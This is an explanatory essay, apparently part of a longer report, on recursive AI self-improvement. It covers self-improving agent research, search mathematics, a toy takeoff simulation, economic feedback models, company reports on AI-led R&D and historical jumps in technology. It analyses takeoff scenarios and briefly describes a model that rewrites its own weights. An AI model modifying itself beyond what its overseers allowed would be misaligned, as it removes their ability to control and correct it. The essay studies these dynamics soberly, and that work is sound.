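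Other results from 2026 show large gains that may soon run out. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a fixed Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by letting agents compare their failures across tasks and with agents from other lines of descent. Less than seven points remain to be gained on that test. In *The Trinity* (2026), four rounds of self-improvement added 34.1 points on the training benchmarks, 24.7 of them in the first round, and 22 points on unseen benchmarks, 15.6 of them in the first round.

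Most of these systems leave the language model unchanged. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes an exception, in which a model writes programs that change its own weights, so each accepted change alters the model that writes the next program.

### Good ancestors

The DGM's archive keeps agents that are valuable because of their descendants. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studied this effect in a model where each program designs its successors and people decide how much computing each one gets. A program's long-run success depends on what he calls its *lineage exponent*, an average growth rate over all its future generations.

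Suppose one program's line of descendants doubles every generation, while another's stays the same size for two generations and then triples every generation after that. The second line is larger from the sixth generation onwards, but a search that judged programs after two generations would have discarded the second program.

Harris also proved that average fitness need not rise, because programs can design worse successors. Average fitness does converge to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy of itself. An archive gives a search similar protection against losing its best designs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that uses the performance of an agent's whole family to guide the search.

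### What more tries can buy

Even a tireless searcher gets less from each try if good ideas become rare quickly. Suppose every try has a random value. With an *exponential tail*, the chance that a try exceeds x is e^(−x/b), so each further increase of b makes success about 2.7 times as rare. With a *power-law tail* the chance is x^(−α), and doubling x always divides it by the same factor. The best of N tries is then roughly

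b × ln N for the exponential tail, and N^(1/α) for the power law.

Ten times as many tries add a constant, 2.3b, in the first case. In the second they multiply the best result by a constant, 10^(1/α). With b = 1 and α = 2:

| Tries | Best result, exponential tail | Best result, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 316 |
| 10 million | 16.1 | 3,162 |

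In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum based a model of economic growth on this kind of search. If research effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, a power-law tail produces steady percentage growth in productivity, while an exponential tail produces only a fixed yearly increase, which is a smaller percentage each year.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones later found another route to steady growth. If ideas are combinations of ingredients, n ingredients make 2^n possible recipes. Even with an exponential tail, the best of them is worth about 0.69 × b × n, where b is the scale of the tail, so 1% more ingredients raises its value by about 1%. Finding that recipe is hard, because 60 ingredients already make about 10^18 combinations. A better searcher could matter most here, by picking out promising combinations without testing the rest.

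### When the searcher gets faster

Now let the searcher improve with its finds. Take an exponential tail with b = 1, so that quality is ln N after N tries, and suppose that each extra unit of quality multiplies the speed of the search by e^k. The number of tries grows as

dN/dt = N^k

If the search starts with one try behind it, the totals are:

| Time | Fixed searcher (k = 0) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
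|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 22,000 | no finite value after time 2 |

At k = 0.5, the searcher speeds up, but good ideas become rare even faster. Quality therefore still grows only with the logarithm of time, as it does for the fixed searcher, though about twice as fast in the long run. At k = 1, the two effects balance and quality rises in a straight line. Above 1, the equation has quality reaching infinity in a finite time. In practice, something the equation leaves out, such as computing power or data, becomes the limit.

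Delay also limits how quickly AI systems can improve themselves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the time between an improvement and the faster research it leads to. If every improvement needed a six-month training run before it could help, ten rounds of feedback would take five years, however large the gains.

### A toy takeoff

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav (2020), simulates a program that searches for a more intelligent version of itself. The possible programs are points on a grid, each with an intelligence value. At every step the program moves to its best neighbour, then searches a block of the grid around it and jumps to the best point there. The number of points in the block grows with the square of the program's intelligence. The program's resources also grow by 0.1% per step.

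The simulation covered 14 grids with one to eight dimensions. In nine of them, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, in one case by a factor of about 16. A program stayed at a local peak until its block grew wide enough to include a higher one.

The five grids without such jumps were the five smallest. On a one-dimensional grid, a program with an intelligence of 128 checks more than 16,000 points in each direction, so it soon searches all of a small grid and has nothing left to find.

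The values came from an algorithm for drawing mountain scenery, and a different way of assigning them would change the result. Suppose instead that every point had an independent random value. With an exponential tail and an average of 10, a program of intelligence I would find a best value of about 20 × ln I. Starting at 10, it would move to 46, then 77 and 87, and stall near 90. With a power-law tail and α = 1.5, it would go from 10 to 22, 60, 235 and 1,450, and keep accelerating. With α = 3, it would usually find nothing better than itself.

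In the model, jumps can happen without any change in the search method. This doesn't establish that they are likely in AI, because niplav chose the landscape arbitrarily. niplav also ran each grid only once, thinks the real space of programs looks nothing like these grids, and rates confidence in the post as "highly unlikely".

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned the condition on k into something that AI companies could measure. They define *algorithmic efficiency* by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Progress in efficiency depends on two loops. Past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it also produces more capable models, which then help with the research. Progress accelerates without more researchers or computing if

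(effect of efficiency on its own progress) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on progress) > 1

Each effect is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In industries from farming to computer chips, the first term alone is well below one because improvements get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on this index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

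Even 9% per point is a large gain, because the index rises by about 15 points a year. Research productivity would have been growing nearly fourfold annually, or eightfold at the 15% threshold. Yet the index has risen at a fairly steady rate. Either research is getting harder almost as fast as AI speeds it up, or the reports overstate how much AI helps.

Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the model's calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the model, acceleration can also start and then fade if experiments, data or human judgement become the bottleneck.

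### What the companies report

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its programming tool Claude Code. It also reported that code output per person has risen eightfold. In September 2026 Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models.

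Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart from OpenAI showing how much its median researcher spends on coding agents. This spending rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses the steepest increase began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show heavy use, but they don't show that progress is faster. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's own system card of September 2026 found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam likewise argued that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat.

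*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it brings a large harvest in the first year, but after that the harvest again depends on how fast people on ladders can pick. Rapid early gains, like those in *The Trinity*, are therefore weak evidence about the size of later gains.

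AI systems may be getting better at research, however. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, published a paper in September 2026 with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. In some of its tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Cunningham and colleagues caution that even full automation would not guarantee explosive progress, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could still grow faster than AI improved.

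### A steady index and a sudden score

Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since its growth sped up in 2024. In the same period, progress looked much more sudden on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best score rose from 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 to 62.7% on 3 September.

Both can be accurate, because the index, like a model's overall loss, can hide a jump on a single test. The ARC-AGI-3 rise also looks steadier when each score is divided by its distance from 100%. This ratio was 0.005 in March, 0.43 in late July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and 1.7 in September, with GPT-6 Astra. It roughly tripled every month in both periods.

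Three scores from different models are weak evidence of a trend, and it is easy to find a scale afterwards on which they look smooth. In March, a forecaster had only one score, close to zero, which was consistent with models solving the test within months or failing it for years.

The software around the model matters here, as it did for the DGM. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The model's weights were the same in both cases.

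### Jumps in older technologies

The history of technology gives a rough base rate for sudden gains. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten jumps clearly amounted to more than a century of progress.

Some of the ten came from a new physical principle. The first nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive, and the telegraph carried messages across the Atlantic without a ship. In 1987, a new ceramic superconductor worked at about 93 degrees above absolute zero, while the record a year or so earlier was 23 degrees. Others came from building on an unusual scale. The SS *Great Eastern* of 1858, which lost its owners a great deal of money, was several times larger than any ship before it.

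Ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts looked partly at cases where people already suspected one. Many of the trends also run for decades or centuries, so the chance of a jump in any particular year is small. But AI has many measures on which a jump could occur, and past trends in technologies such as ships and explosives offer few close precedents for a search that improves the system doing the searching.

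The method's results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. ARC-AGI-3 had no earlier trend when it appeared, so nobody can say how many years of progress the rise in its scores represents. On Epoch's index, even a ten-year jump would mean a gain of about 150 points at once, compared with the 41 points that separate GPT-4 in 2023 from GPT-6 Astra.
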